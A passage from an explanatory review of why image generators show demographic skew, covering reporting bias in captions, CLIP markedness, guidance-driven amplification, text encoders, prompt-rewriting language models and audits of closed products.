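The two measures broadly agreed on which categories were male and which female, with a correlation of 0.5, but the pictures were more extreme in both directions and leaned further towards men overall. The pictures averaged 0.14, equivalent to 57% men, compared with 0.03 for the text. The text scale does not measure a share of people, so the size of this gap depends partly on how the team aligned the two scales, although other alignments gave similar results.

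Guilbeault and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that writers can leave out a person's gender but photographers seldom can, as with the boss addressing workers. Image generators therefore learn from images that are more gendered than text, even when the captions are neutral.

### Do the associations reflect real differences?

One objection is that many of these associations are accurate. More men than women work as mechanics, men commit most crimes, and parts of the Middle East have had long wars. If the data simply reflect the world, it seems odd to call them stereotyped.

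Guilbeault and colleagues matched 685 occupations with official US employment figures for 2019. The average lean towards men was 0.08 in those figures and 0.15 in the pictures, while the text was neutral. Actual employment could therefore account for roughly half of the male lean in the pictures, and the rest must come from which pictures people take, publish and find through Google. The main searches were run from New York, but searches from Amsterdam, Bangalore, Frankfurt, Singapore and Toronto gave the same overall result.

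The objection is harder to settle for race and region. Girrbach and colleagues concede that some of the topics may reflect existing conditions and that pictures of people who look Middle Eastern often do show armed conflict. Some regional topics, such as cricket for South Asian men, were also predictable because the team had used country names in captions to build its race labels.

But the dataset is not a fair sample of life in each region. The captions are mostly in English, and the countries they name are disproportionately English-speaking or industrialised. Countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia appear less often than their populations would suggest. If English-language sites mention a place mainly when something has gone wrong, the training data will contain many pictures of soldiers there and few of everyday life.

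Whether an association matches the labour market also has little bearing on the cause of the skew, because the generator has learned it from the data either way. Its accuracy does affect how people should judge the output.

### What people leave out

The idea that people write about the unusual and omit the obvious comes from research on text. Programs that learn common sense by reading often assume that the more frequently people write about something, the more common it is. To show how badly this assumption can fail, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*.

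| Word or phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
| breathed | 725,034 |
| hugged | 610,040 |
| was late | 368,922 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

A program that used these counts to estimate how often things happen would rate murder as nearly four times as common as breathing. Gordon and Van Durme called the gap between the world and how people describe it "reporting bias". They traced it partly to a principle of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. For example, people specify a pencil's color if it is blue but not if it is yellow, and they mention how many legs a man has if he has only one.

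People do sometimes describe ordinary features. "Brown hair" occurs more often in the same text than "red hair", with 594,997 mentions against 382,989. But the real gap between the two colours is much larger than this, so writers mention the unusual colour at a higher rate. The same thing can happen with gender.

Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, found the same habit in picture captions. In one example, a caption describes a Vespa scooter as yellow, while the caption of a picture of bananas omits their colour. They measured such omissions in MS COCO, a collection of photographs with both captions and a separate list of the objects in each picture. Although each photograph had five captions, the most neglected kind of object appeared in the captions only about half as often as in the pictures. Many of the omitted objects were small, so typicality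 was not the only reason for leaving them out.

A program that learns to label pictures from such captions will copy the omissions, learning when people say "yellow" rather than when something is yellow. Misra and colleagues addressed this by training two classifiers together, one to estimate whether a thing is visible and another to estimate whether a person would mention it. On pictures tagged by Flickr users, this method performed twice as well as an ordinary classifier. The improvement suggests that the omissions follow a pattern a model can learn and are not just carelessness.

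The more recent *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) extends the argument to the web-scale data that current models use. According to the paper, people who write captions tend to leave out the number of objects, their relative positions and what happened before or after, unless told to include them. It also explains this with Grice's principles. If the omissions come from the way people normally communicate, ten times as many captions of the same kind will contain the same omissions.

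### Who counts as just "a person"

Linguists have a related idea called markedness. In a pair such as "lion" and "lioness", the plain word is the general term and the other carries an extra ending, or mark. The distinction also applies to social groups, since people tend to name a characteristic when it differs from what they consider normal.

Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, tested whether CLIP had learned this habit. For each of 86,744 faces from FairFace, they had CLIP choose the best label from "a photo of a person" and a set of labels that named a race. They counted a face as unmarked if the plain label scored highest. They repeated the test with gender labels and with age labels, using equal numbers from each group.

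CLIP assigned the plain label to 47.9% of white people, compared with below 16.9% of Middle Eastern people and 5.0% or less of each of the Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Latino groups. In the gender test, it assigned the plain label to 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. The share also varied with age, from 59.0% for people in their thirties to 6.7% for those over 70.

Selective captions would produce this result. CLIP learns to match each picture with its own caption rather than with the captions of other pictures. If captions seldom mention that a white person is white, a label that includes the word "white" will be a poor match for a white face. But the evidence is indirect, because nobody outside OpenAI can count how often CLIP's training captions name a race. The larger number of white people in web pictures may also have contributed.

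A later test gave a less clear result. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compared only two labels at a time, such as "a photo of a person" and "a photo of a white person", on three sets of faces. CLIP matched 51.15%, 54.12% and 32.58% of white faces to the label that didn't mention race. In two of the sets, that share was significantly lower for the other groups. The paper concludes that white is the default race in CLIP, but in the set with the 32.58% figure, CLIP matched about two-thirds of white faces to the "white" label.

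The pattern also appears in generated pictures. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes an experiment by Ghosh and Caliskan in which Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" most resembled its pictures of light-skinned Western men and least resembled those of non-binary and non-Western people. In another experiment, generators guided by CLIP were given a starting picture of a Black person, and they lightened the person's skin when the prompt described the person as American.

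### A thousand mechanics

Selective captions can change what a generator draws even if nobody has removed a picture or written a false caption. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pictures of mechanics, 200 of them women, and the captions mention gender for 68% of the women and 30% of the men. The picture counts are hypothetical, but the percentages come from a sample of LAION captions that Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, searched for gendered words, pronouns and first names.

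| Captions | Women | Men | Total | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender mentioned | 136 | 240 | 376 | 36% |
| Gender not mentioned | 64 | 560 | 624 | 10% |
| All | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |

Women are 20% of all the mechanics, but only about 10% of those whose captions leave gender out. The general formula is

u = w(1 − a) / [w(1 − a) + (1 − w)(1 − b)]

Here w is the share of women among all pictures of the occupation, a is the rate at which captions mention gender for women, and b is the rate for men. The result, u, is the share of women among pictures whose captions do not mention gender. For the mechanics:

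u = (0.2 × 0.32) / (0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.70) = 0.064 / 0.624 ≈ 10.3%

A generator learns what to draw for the prompt "a female mechanic" from captions such as "female mechanic repairing a motorcycle". The prompt "a mechanic" is more like the captions that leave gender out, and 90% of the pictures with those captions show men. A generator that learned the data perfectly would therefore draw women about 10% of the time for that prompt. Women are twice as common in the full set of 1,000 pictures, so anyone who compared the output with that set might blame the generator for the difference.

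It is easier to see what drives the shift if the formula is written as a ratio of women to men:

u / (1 − u) = [w / (1 − w)] × [(1 − a) / (1 − b)]

The last factor is the rate at which captions omit gender for women, divided by the rate at which they omit it for men. For the mechanics it is 0.32 / 0.70, or about 0.46, which reduces the ratio from one woman for every four men to about one for every nine. The same rates would make an occupation with equal numbers of men and women look 31% female. If captions mentioned gender equally often for both, the factor would be 1 and the ratio would not change, however rarely they mentioned it. In an occupation where writers single out the men, as in "male nurse", the effect would be reversed and the generator would draw even more women.

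Real generators do not separate captions this neatly. "Female mechanic" and "mechanic" share a word, and the text encoder gives them similar vectors, so pictures with the first caption probably also influence what the network draws for the second. This would bring the share of women back towards 20%. Many newer generators use captions written by a vision-language model, which could also reduce the effect if the model mentions gender as consistently for men as for women. But better captions would only return the share to the 20% in the pictures, so any stereotype in the photographs themselves would remain.

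### Stereotypes that fail to appear

Omission could also hide some stereotypes. In *A Friendly Face*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023) gave DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion prompts such as "portrait of a threatening person", using adjectives from 16 pairs of opposite traits in a psychological model of stereotypes. They generated 12 pictures for each adjective with each system, and themselves labelled the gender, skin colour and age of the people shown. They used surveys of North American stereotypes to predict which groups would appear for each kind of adjective.

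Several predictions were correct. Midjourney drew more men for words such as "dominating" and more women for words such as "powerless", and all three systems tended to draw darker-skinned men for "poor". Other predictions were wrong. The surveys suggested that words for unfriendly or dishonest people would produce darker skin, but DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion drew lighter-skinned people for these words than for their opposites. "Threatening" contributed to this result in both systems.

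Fraser and colleagues suggest that captions may be part of the reason. They cite van Miltenburg's research on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, which found that caption writers usually mentioned a baby's race only if the baby was Black or Asian. If caption writers also leave out traits that they expect a group to have, the words for those traits will rarely appear with pictures of that group, and the generator will have little chance to learn the connection.

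The two parts of the data explanation would then have opposite effects. Stereotyped association puts a group and a trait together in the data more often, while omission removes the word for the trait from some of the captions where it applies. Without counting captions, a researcher could explain any result afterwards by citing association when the stereotype appears and omission when it does not.

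Fraser and colleagues did not count captions, and they offer other possible reasons for the differences. OpenAI had already changed DALL·E 2 to give more varied results for prompts about people. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion are designed to produce attractive pictures, which may favour young faces and women. With only 12 pictures per adjective, some of the surprising results may also be due to chance.

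## The case that the generator adds bias of its own

The first two explanations place the cause in the training data. The third is that a generator can create a skew that was absent from its training pictures or enlarge one that was present. Adjusting a sampling setting can change the share of men and women that a trained network draws, without any change to the data or retraining. Researchers use the term bias amplification when the skew in generated pictures is larger than in comparable training pictures.

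The extra skew could come from the network itself, the sampling program, the text encoder, or a language model that rewrites the user's prompt.

### How guidance changes the odds

The theory is clearest for guidance. At each sampling step, the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The program then exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = estimate with prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

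At w = 0 there is no guidance. Larger values push the picture further from what the network would draw without a prompt and closer to what is distinctive about the prompt. Some software uses the scale γ = 1 + w instead, so γ = 1 means no guidance.

According to Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, this procedure implicitly aims for pictures with probabilities proportional to p(x | c)^(1+w) × p(x)^(−w). Here p(x | c) is the probability of picture x given prompt c, and p(x) is its probability without a prompt. For a feature with two values, such as perceived gender, the idealised effect is

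guided odds = (odds for the prompt)^(1+w) / (overall odds)^w

The odds are the number of men divided by the number of women. This version of the formula assumes that the prompt changes only how many men and women appear, not how either group looks. That is a simplification, because a prompt such as "an engineer" also changes clothes and backgrounds.

Suppose that 80% of the pictures for a prompt show men, while men and women are equally common overall. The odds for the prompt are 4 and the overall odds are 1. With w = 1:

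guided odds = 4² / 1 = 16, and 16 / 17 ≈ 94% men

A network that had learned its data perfectly would therefore draw 94% men instead of 80%. The result depends on the overall share of men as well as the share for the prompt.

| Men among pictures for the prompt | Men among all pictures | Men drawn with w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 50% | 99% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 80% | 36% |

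In the third row, men are as common for the prompt as they are overall, so guidance doesn't change their share. In the last row, men are a majority for the prompt but less common than they are overall, and guidance turns them into a minority. In the ideal case, guidance amplifies the association between a group and a prompt but doesn't change a shortage that is the same throughout the data. Truncation in GANs, by contrast, makes such a shortage worse.

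The formula also predicts that the first small increases in guidance have the largest effect. In the 80% example, the share of men rises by 14 points between w = 0 and w = 1, but by only about 4 more between w = 1 and w = 2. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real generators. The researchers measured the share of women at five guidance settings for 33 occupations, using Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2, and the share changed mainly at the lower settings. The results of an audit at one setting may therefore not hold at another, as *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out.

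### Why real sampling departs from the formula

At w = 6.5, the usual setting for Stable Diffusion, the formula would give about one woman in 33,000 pictures in the 80% example. Such an extreme figure suggests that the formula describes real sampling only loosely.

This happens because the program combines two estimates at each noise level instead of adjusting the finished pictures' probabilities directly. Noise blurs different kinds of picture into one another, and combining the blurred distributions does not give a blurred version of the intended one, so the errors carry through to the final picture. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024) demonstrates this with simulated data in two well-separated clusters of equal size, with a prompt that asks for one of them. Ideal guidance would leave that cluster almost unchanged, but two standard samplers each produced something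 different.

In practice, guidance can also make an even split uneven. Pfrommer and colleagues tested FLUX-Klein-9B, a recent open generator, on prompts that produced two variants about equally often without guidance, such as a subject facing left or right. They used the same 512 starting noises at every guidance setting and had a vision-language model label the results. As guidance increased, one variant became more common. If the two variants are also equally common overall, the odds formula predicts no change.

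Pfrommer and colleagues' theory predicts that the variant that becomes more common will be the one the generator would draw from a starting noise of zero. They approximated that starting point by removing the coarse patterns from ordinary noise, and the variant it produced was the one that became more common. Some of the other variant remained even under strong guidance. They did not test gender or race, but the same mechanism could skew the images of an occupation toward one gender or race even if its training pictures were balanced.

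### The same model with different sampling settings

Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, tested how much sampling settings affect bias when the trained model stays fixed. They measured bias as the share of generated pictures that fit an association in the training data. One of their datasets, Biased MNIST, consists of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. Each digit has an assigned colour, and the researchers choose how often the two appear together, so they know the exact baseline.

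With weak guidance and few sampling steps, the association appeared less often in the models' images than in the training data, but with strong guidance it appeared more often. The same trained model could therefore reduce or amplify bias. Adding sampling steps also strengthened the association, though in the small models this happened only when the sampler added fresh random noise during sampling.

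Roos and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that a sampler with few steps makes numerical errors, which push some pictures off the most common path and towards rarer results. The second is that fresh noise can move a picture from one path to another, so if most paths lead to the common result, more jumps will usually mean more pictures that end there. Noise had little effect at the very start, when the background colour was probably still undecided, or at the end, when it was already fixed.

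An odd result from the ten-digit version supports the idea that guidance exaggerates whatever differs from the average. Strong guidance amplified the colours of digits 0 to 5 but weakened or erased those of 6 to 9. The 9s were assigned grey, which is close to the average of all the colours, so pushing pictures away from the average removed it. Roos and colleagues switched to two digits, one red and one green, to measure the effect of guidance fairly.

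They also gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of steps from 6 to 250. The share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so women fell from about one picture in 20 to one in 77. An automatic quality score stopped improving well before the skew stopped growing. Changing the number of steps, an ordinary speed setting, can therefore remove about three quarters of the few women the model draws. This result does not show that the model amplifies bias in its training data, because they did not estimate the share of men among comparable training pictures of lawyers.

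The baseline is also unclear in Roos and colleagues' experiment with faces. They trained a model on BFFHQ, a subset of FFHQ in which most young people are women and most older people are men. *BiaSwap* (2021), which introduced the dataset, reports a training set of 19,200 pictures. Roos and colleagues say 95% of the pictures fit the pattern, but some of their charts show a baseline of 0.995. *Mitigating Bias in Dataset Distillation* (2024) supports the higher figure, reporting that 0.5% of the pictures go against the pattern.

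If 99.5% of the training images fitted the pattern, the training set would contain 96 exceptions, and at 95% it would contain 960. A generator whose output fitted the pattern 97% of the time would have amplified the bias relative to the 95% baseline but reduced it relative to the 99.5% baseline. Unless the team used two versions of the dataset, some of its claims about faces use the wrong baseline. The Biased MNIST results do not have this problem.

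These experiments make it harder to say what a model has learned. Roos and colleagues argue that a model's true distribution is the one it produces with a very large number of sampling steps, when numerical errors are small. By that standard, a sampler that uses few steps could make a model look less biased than it is.

Developers can speed up a generator by training a second network to imitate it in far fewer steps. *DefaultShift* (2026) compared several of these faster models with their slower originals, using 32 occupation prompts and 64 starting noises for each prompt. The measure of perceived gender bias rose by 0.070 in Turbo, barely changed in LCM and Lightning, and fell by 0.026 in a version of LCM based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Turbo also shifted perceived skin tone the most. Speeding up a generator can therefore change who appears in its images, but not in a consistent direction.

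### Generators without prompts or guidance

If the network itself amplifies bias, the effect should remain without prompts or guidance, so Zhang and colleagues chose unprompted models. They repeated the earlier CelebA comparison on DeepFashion, a collection of clothing photographs.

| Training data | Average shift, clear-cut attributes | Average shift, graded attributes |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 0.71 points | 3.25 points |
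| DeepFashion (clothes) | 0.98 points | 4.73 points |

This analysis treats "male" as a clear-cut attribute, because the classifier placed few faces near its dividing line, and "young" as a graded one. The shifts for graded attributes are partly an artefact of the classifier, but sampling error alone does not explain them. Random samples of 10,000 real pictures differed from the full set by much less than the generated pictures did, and models trained from three random starting points generally produced the same shares.

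The averages count a shift towards the rarer value the same as a shift towards the common one, so they do not measure amplification. But the average shift for clear-cut attributes is less than one percentage point, so any built-in tendency to enlarge majorities is probably weak, at least in large diffusion models trained on plenty of data. Zhang and colleagues caution that the result may not extend to other datasets or to generators that take prompts.

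In *Gaussian Harmony*, Pal, Kannan and colleagues (2023) trained unprompted diffusion models on subsets of FairFace and FFHQ that were half men and half women. The model trained on the FairFace subset drew more men than women. A model trained on another subset, with equal numbers of white people, Black people and everyone else, drew too many white people.

The model trained on the balanced FFHQ subset drew too many women, so diffusion models do not have a general preference for men. The result from the other balanced set is therefore weaker evidence against the data explanations than it first appears, even though neither gender is under-represented in a set that is half male. Pal and colleagues attribute the direction of each shift to the gender distribution in the training set, but this cannot be right because the two sets have the same distribution. They show the results only as bar charts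 without numbers, so the size of the shifts is hard to judge.

A poor fit to the data seems a more likely cause. The balanced subsets were smaller than the full datasets. Perera and Patel, whose set-up Pal and colleagues followed, also found skews with no consistent direction. The classifier could also have contributed. Pal and colleagues compared the classifier's labels for generated faces with its labels for real ones, which cancels its errors only if it makes the same errors on both. Together with Zhang and colleagues' results, the experiment suggests that a diffusion model can add a skew of its own when it learns badly, but that this is not inevitable.

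### The discriminator in StyleGAN3

A GAN could add bias through its discriminator, the network that trains the generator by judging whether pictures are real or generated. In *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024) studied the discriminator of StyleGAN3, a widely used face generator trained on FFHQ. They had it score FFHQ's photographs, all of them real, and asked 300 people to label the race of faces with the highest and lowest scores.

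Of the 100 faces the discriminator scored highest, 74% were white and none were Black. Black people were the largest group among the 100 it scored lowest. Brighter pictures scored higher, although very bright pictures were rare in the dataset. Many of the highest-scoring photographs showed people with pink hair. Grissom and colleagues conclude that the discriminator does not simply favour whatever is common in its training data.

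The low scores are better evidence of racial bias than the high ones. Maluleke and colleagues found that FFHQ was 69% white and 4% Black. At those shares, a random 100 photographs would include about 69 white people, not far below the 74 among the high scores, and would include no Black people about 2% of the time. But Black people would almost never be the largest group in a random 100, as they are among the low scores.

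Grissom and colleagues then used the discriminator to score 1,043 faces from Google Image Search that it had not seen in training. White men with short hair received the highest scores and Black men with long hair the lowest. Long hair lowered men's scores in all three racial groups, but among women it made a clear difference only for Black women.

The team infers that a biased discriminator will produce a biased generator, but did not measure the generator's output. This inference is uncertain because, in the standard theory of GANs, an ideal discriminator gives low scores to types of pictures that the generator makes more often than they occur in the data. A low score for Black faces could in principle mean that the generator was drawing too many of them, or that real ones were hard to tell from its drawings. Moreover, Maluleke and colleagues found that an earlier StyleGAN matched the racial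 shares of its training data. The study therefore shows racial bias in one trained discriminator, but the effect of that bias on the generated pictures is unknown.

### The borrowed text encoder

Demographic skew can enter a prompted generator before image generation begins, because the text encoder's vectors for "a nurse" may already be closer to those for women than to those for men.

*LightFair* (2025) measured how far a neutral prompt was from each gender in the space that CLIP uses for both text and pictures. The larger the difference between the two distances, the more skewed the generated pictures were. The researchers also found more bias in the pictures than in the text vectors. They conclude that the text encoder introduces bias and the noise-predicting network amplifies it. Because they used CLIP for the comparison, some of the measured bias may come from how CLIP processes pictures.

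Changing the encoder is a stronger test of its effect than measuring it, because the image network and its training pictures stay the same, so any change in the output must come through the encoder. *LightFair* modified an encoder to reduce bias, and the pictures generated with it became less biased too. *SANER* (2024) made a similar swap in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and had people label the gender in pictures from neutral prompts such as "A photo of a designer".

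A changed encoder can reduce skew by compensating for bias elsewhere in the model, so a successful swap does not prove that the original encoder caused all of the skew. Zaleska and colleagues greatly reduced gender skew by altering a few layers of the image network and leaving the encoder unchanged, so changing either part can help control the skew.

The encoder's bias may itself come from under-representation or stereotypes in CLIP's training data. Balancing the image network's training pictures would not change that.

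### Language models and hidden instructions

Many current products use a language model to expand the user's prompt, as OpenAI's DALL·E 3 did in 2023. The language model usually also receives a system prompt, which contains developer instructions that the user does not see. If the language model turns "a doctor" into a paragraph about a grey-haired man, the image generator will draw a man regardless of what share of the doctors in its training pictures were men.

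Developers can also bias a generator toward diversity, as Google did with its Gemini chatbot. In February 2024, users asked Gemini for pictures of German soldiers from 1943, and some of the results showed Black and Asian people in uniform. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but that the tuning did not account for cases where a range was clearly wrong.

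Photographs of wartime German soldiers overwhelmingly show white men, so a generator that simply reproduced its training data would not have made these pictures. "Tuning" could mean further training, instructions added to the prompt, or both. In either case, a deliberate correction had changed who appeared, even where the user's wording implied a particular group.

In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) compared four open generators that use language models in this way with four that use older text encoders. They wrote 1,024 prompts, ranging from a bare occupation to a long description, and generated ten pictures for each. Their bias score runs from 0, when all groups appear equally often, to 1. It averages the results for gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, leaving out any attribute the prompt specifies.

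The generators with language models had higher scores at every level of prompt complexity and followed the prompts more closely. But the eight generators also differ in training data, size and design, so the comparison cannot show that the language models caused the difference.

Removing the system prompt gives a cleaner test because everything else stays the same. Park and colleagues did this with Qwen-Image and SANA1.5, and also tried several replacement prompts.

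| Test | Qwen-Image | SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts, original system prompt | 0.902 | 0.876 |
| All prompts, no system prompt | 0.890 | 0.867 |
| Bare occupations, original system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| Bare occupations, no system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Bare occupations, fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Bare occupations, rewritten user prompt | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| Bare occupations, instruction written for each prompt | 0.804 | 0.746 |

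Without the system prompt, the average score fell by only about 0.01, and SANA1.5's gender score rose from 0.906 to 0.916. The system prompt therefore accounts for little of the skew in these two systems, much less than the paper's emphasis on system prompts suggests.

Park and colleagues have better evidence that the system prompt affects the representation of the text before a picture is generated. When they converted the internal representations of neutral prompts back into words, the results often contained gendered terms, and removing the system prompt made these terms much rarer. The demographic attributes in the decoded text matched those in the pictures 64% of the time, which shows a connection, but the decoded text failed to predict the attributes in many pictures.

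A fixed instruction to be fair made both systems slightly more skewed. Rewriting the user's prompt had little effect, perhaps because the language model made changes such as "A doctor" to "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which describes varied settings rather than varied people. The most successful method, Park and colleagues' own, had the language model identify likely stereotypes in each prompt and write a new system prompt to counter them. It reduced SANA1.5's score by 0.111 without retraining, but the scores remained far from zero.

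### What audits of closed products can show

Researchers who audit a commercial product usually see only their prompts and the resulting pictures, but they can still learn a great deal about the model's behaviour from these. In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) used four open models to generate 66,240 pictures of people in 92 occupations, set in ordinary workplaces, unrelated scenes or no particular scene. Demographic features often stayed the same when the scene had nothing to do with the job. All the models except FLUX.1 drew every dancer as a woman in all three conditions.

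Auditors of a closed product could use the same method to establish that a stereotype persists. But Kolli and colleagues did not compare the generated pictures with training data, so their results cannot show whether the association came from the training pictures, the text encoder or the sampling settings.

Very different systems can produce the same output. If a product draws 94% men for "an engineer", its training pictures of engineers could be 94% male, with the generator reproducing that share. They could be 80% male, with guidance exaggerating the association as in the earlier calculation. They could even be half male, if a language model adds "male" to 88% of the prompts and the generator draws men for half of the remaining 12%.

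A balanced output is equally hard to interpret. If only 10% of the engineers in the training pictures were women, a developer could still reach an even split by adding "female" to about 44% of the prompts. The product would pass an audit of gender balance, but an auditor who concluded that the training data was balanced too would be wrong.

OpenAI's API for DALL·E 3 returned the rewritten prompt with each image, so an auditor could count how often the language model had added a gender and how often the image generator had chosen one. Auditors can also detect changes to a product by repeating an audit, though the developer may be the only one who knows whether it retrained the model or edited an instruction.

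If a closed product draws a little-known garment accurately, it probably learned from pictures of that garment, unless it looked up a reference picture. But the accuracy of the drawing is almost no evidence of how common those pictures were or who was wearing the garment in them. To find that out, researchers would need to count the training pictures and run the generator without prompt rewriting and at several guidance settings. Outsiders can do this only when both the model and its data are public.

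## Where the explanations predict different failures

Even a researcher who has all the training data cannot tell from a neutral prompt alone why a generator draws few women, because under-representation, selective captions and guidance can all produce the same share of women. The explanations predict different results only when somebody changes the data, the captions or the settings.

### Two datasets, one result

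Suppose two new datasets, A and B, each contain 1,000 pictures of engineers. In A, 100 of the engineers are women and no caption mentions gender. In B, 250 are women, and the captions mention gender for 70% of the women and 10% of the men.

A generator that matched the proportions in A would draw women 10% of the time when asked for "an engineer". In B, the pictures that matter most are those whose captions, like the prompt, don't mention gender. They show 75 women and 675 men, so a generator that matched them would also draw women 10% of the time.

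The generator can also produce the 10% figure by itself. Suppose dataset C contains 250 women among its 1,000 engineers, its captions have no gender words, and men and women are equally common in the training data as a whole. In the ideal case, guidance at w = 1 changes the ratio of men to women among engineers from three to one to nine to one, or 10% women.

The table shows what each generator would draw after a single change. The generators for A and B use no guidance.

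| Change | Women drawn, A | Women drawn, B | Women drawn, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Twice as many women | 18% | 18% | 31% |
| No gender words in captions | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| No guidance | 10% | 10% | 25% |

Doubling the number of women, the obvious test for a shortage, doesn't distinguish A from B because it has the same effect in both. Editing the captions does distinguish them, because it has no effect on A and raises B to 25%. Balancing the pictures does too. It fixes A completely, but B reaches only 25% because the captions still single out most of the women. B reaches 50% only if the developer both edits the captions and balances the pictures.

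The real data on engineers look more like B than A. Seshadri and colleagues found that women were 25% of the engineers they sampled from LAION, 40% where the caption indicated gender and 10% where it did not. Women were also 10% of the engineers in the images Stable Diffusion generated, which matches the figure for captions that did not indicate gender. The match is looser for other occupations.

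### What each explanation predicts

In the next table, scarcity means too few pictures of a group across the whole dataset. Each column describes what would happen if its cause acted alone.

| Test | Scarcity | Stereotyped association | Reporting bias | Generator effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | Group is too rare in every role | Too rare in some roles, too common in others | Rarer than in the pictures of a role, if captions single the group out | Share differs from that in pictures with similar captions |
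| Prompt naming the group | Group appears, but badly drawn if pictures are very few | Group appears in stereotyped clothes and settings | Group appears reliably, because many captions name it | Result depends on the text encoder and guidance |
| Variety within the group | Low in every role | Low where the stereotype is narrow | Little change | Low for all groups under strong guidance |
| Picture quality | Worse for the group in every role | Little change, unless the group is very rare in a role | Little change | Varies with the sampling settings |
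| More pictures of the group | Share, variety and quality rise | Stereotype remains unless the new pictures break it | Share rises but stays below that in the pictures | Gap between data and output remains |
| Captions that treat groups alike | No change | No change | Share returns to that in the pictures | No change |
| Stronger guidance | Little change in share | Skew grows | Skew grows | Skew grows, and shrinks again without guidance |

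For the caption rows, the closest evidence is an analogy, because *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* studied counting, position, negation and time, not gender. It compared versions of CLIP trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs, and the larger datasets did not make the models better at handling position or before and after. The researchers then had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Under the standard MS COCO instructions, two captions contained a negation and two described a relation in time. When the researchers asked for these features, the counts rose to 52 and 44.

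Asking a captioning model for one kind of detail had little effect on the others. A developer who asks it to describe clothes and backgrounds therefore cannot assume that it will mention gender consistently.

The same paper excludes colours because models handle unusual combinations of them well. Black looks much the same on shoes as on a horse, whereas "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike. Gender is probably closer to colour in this respect. A generator trained on A could learn the word "female" from pictures of other jobs and still draw a female engineer on request, so selective captions should cause most of their harm when the prompt doesn't specify gender.

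The guidance row has more direct support. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* trained a diffusion model on coloured digits, where digits stood for occupations and colours for gender. The share of red ranged from 20% for one digit to 80% for another, and was 50% overall. Without guidance, the output was about 2 percentage points from the training shares. The gap widened as guidance increased, and its size depended on how far a digit's share of red was from the overall share.

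Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2 showed a related pattern with occupations, but the dividing line was at 61% and 63% women, respectively, instead of 50%. For occupations below the line, the share of women tended to fall as guidance increased, even if women were a slight majority to begin with. The researchers infer that both models generate more women than men when given no prompt, but they could not check this against the training data, which are not public.

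Suppose a developer adds pictures of women, none of them engineers, to dataset C's wider training data until women are 60% of everyone shown. Contrary to the scarcity explanation, the ideal guidance formula predicts that the share of women in images generated for "an engineer" will fall from 10% to about 7%, because being male has become more distinctive of engineers.

Guidance is unlikely to be the main cause, though. In the same experiments with occupations, the share of women in FLUX.2's images varied by an average of 15.9 points between guidance settings, including no guidance. At the worst setting for each occupation, the share was on average 44.3 points from parity. Subtracting the first figure from the second leaves an average skew of at least 28 points at every setting. This suggests that most of the skew was there before guidance acted, although Roos and colleagues found that the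 choice of sampler and its settings can also make a trained model's output more or less biased.

### Women as a test case

Women are a good test of the scarcity explanation because they are common in LAION-400M, where Girrbach and colleagues labelled about 45% of the people with a clear gender as women. If that share alone determined the output, a generator would show slightly too few women in every role.

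An overall shortage of women in the training data cannot explain why image generators show mostly women in some activities and few women in others. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 2.3 million usable pictures that five open models produced from 3,217 prompts about people in everyday situations. Women made up 88% of the people shown looking after babies and 85% of those doing crafts, but 8% of those maintaining cars and 3% of those mowing lawns.

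Pictures of jobs show the same split. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) made 100 pictures for each of 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion, and 96% to 97% of the engineers were men. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) tested six open models on five hospital jobs and labelled the pictures by hand. All 3,000 nurses were women. In the United States, women are about 16% of engineers and 87% of nurses, so the gender imbalance in both sets of pictures is greater than in the workforce.

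Gupta and Brown report that 35% to 42% of the nurses in their pictures were men, including 40% for Stable Diffusion XL, but Vandewiele and colleagues got only female nurses from the same model. The prompts differed, and Gupta and Brown used smaller pictures. They also relied on an automatic classifier, which they checked against one person's labels for 50 random pictures. Only two or three of those would have shown nurses, so the check could easily have missed a tendency to label female nurses as men.

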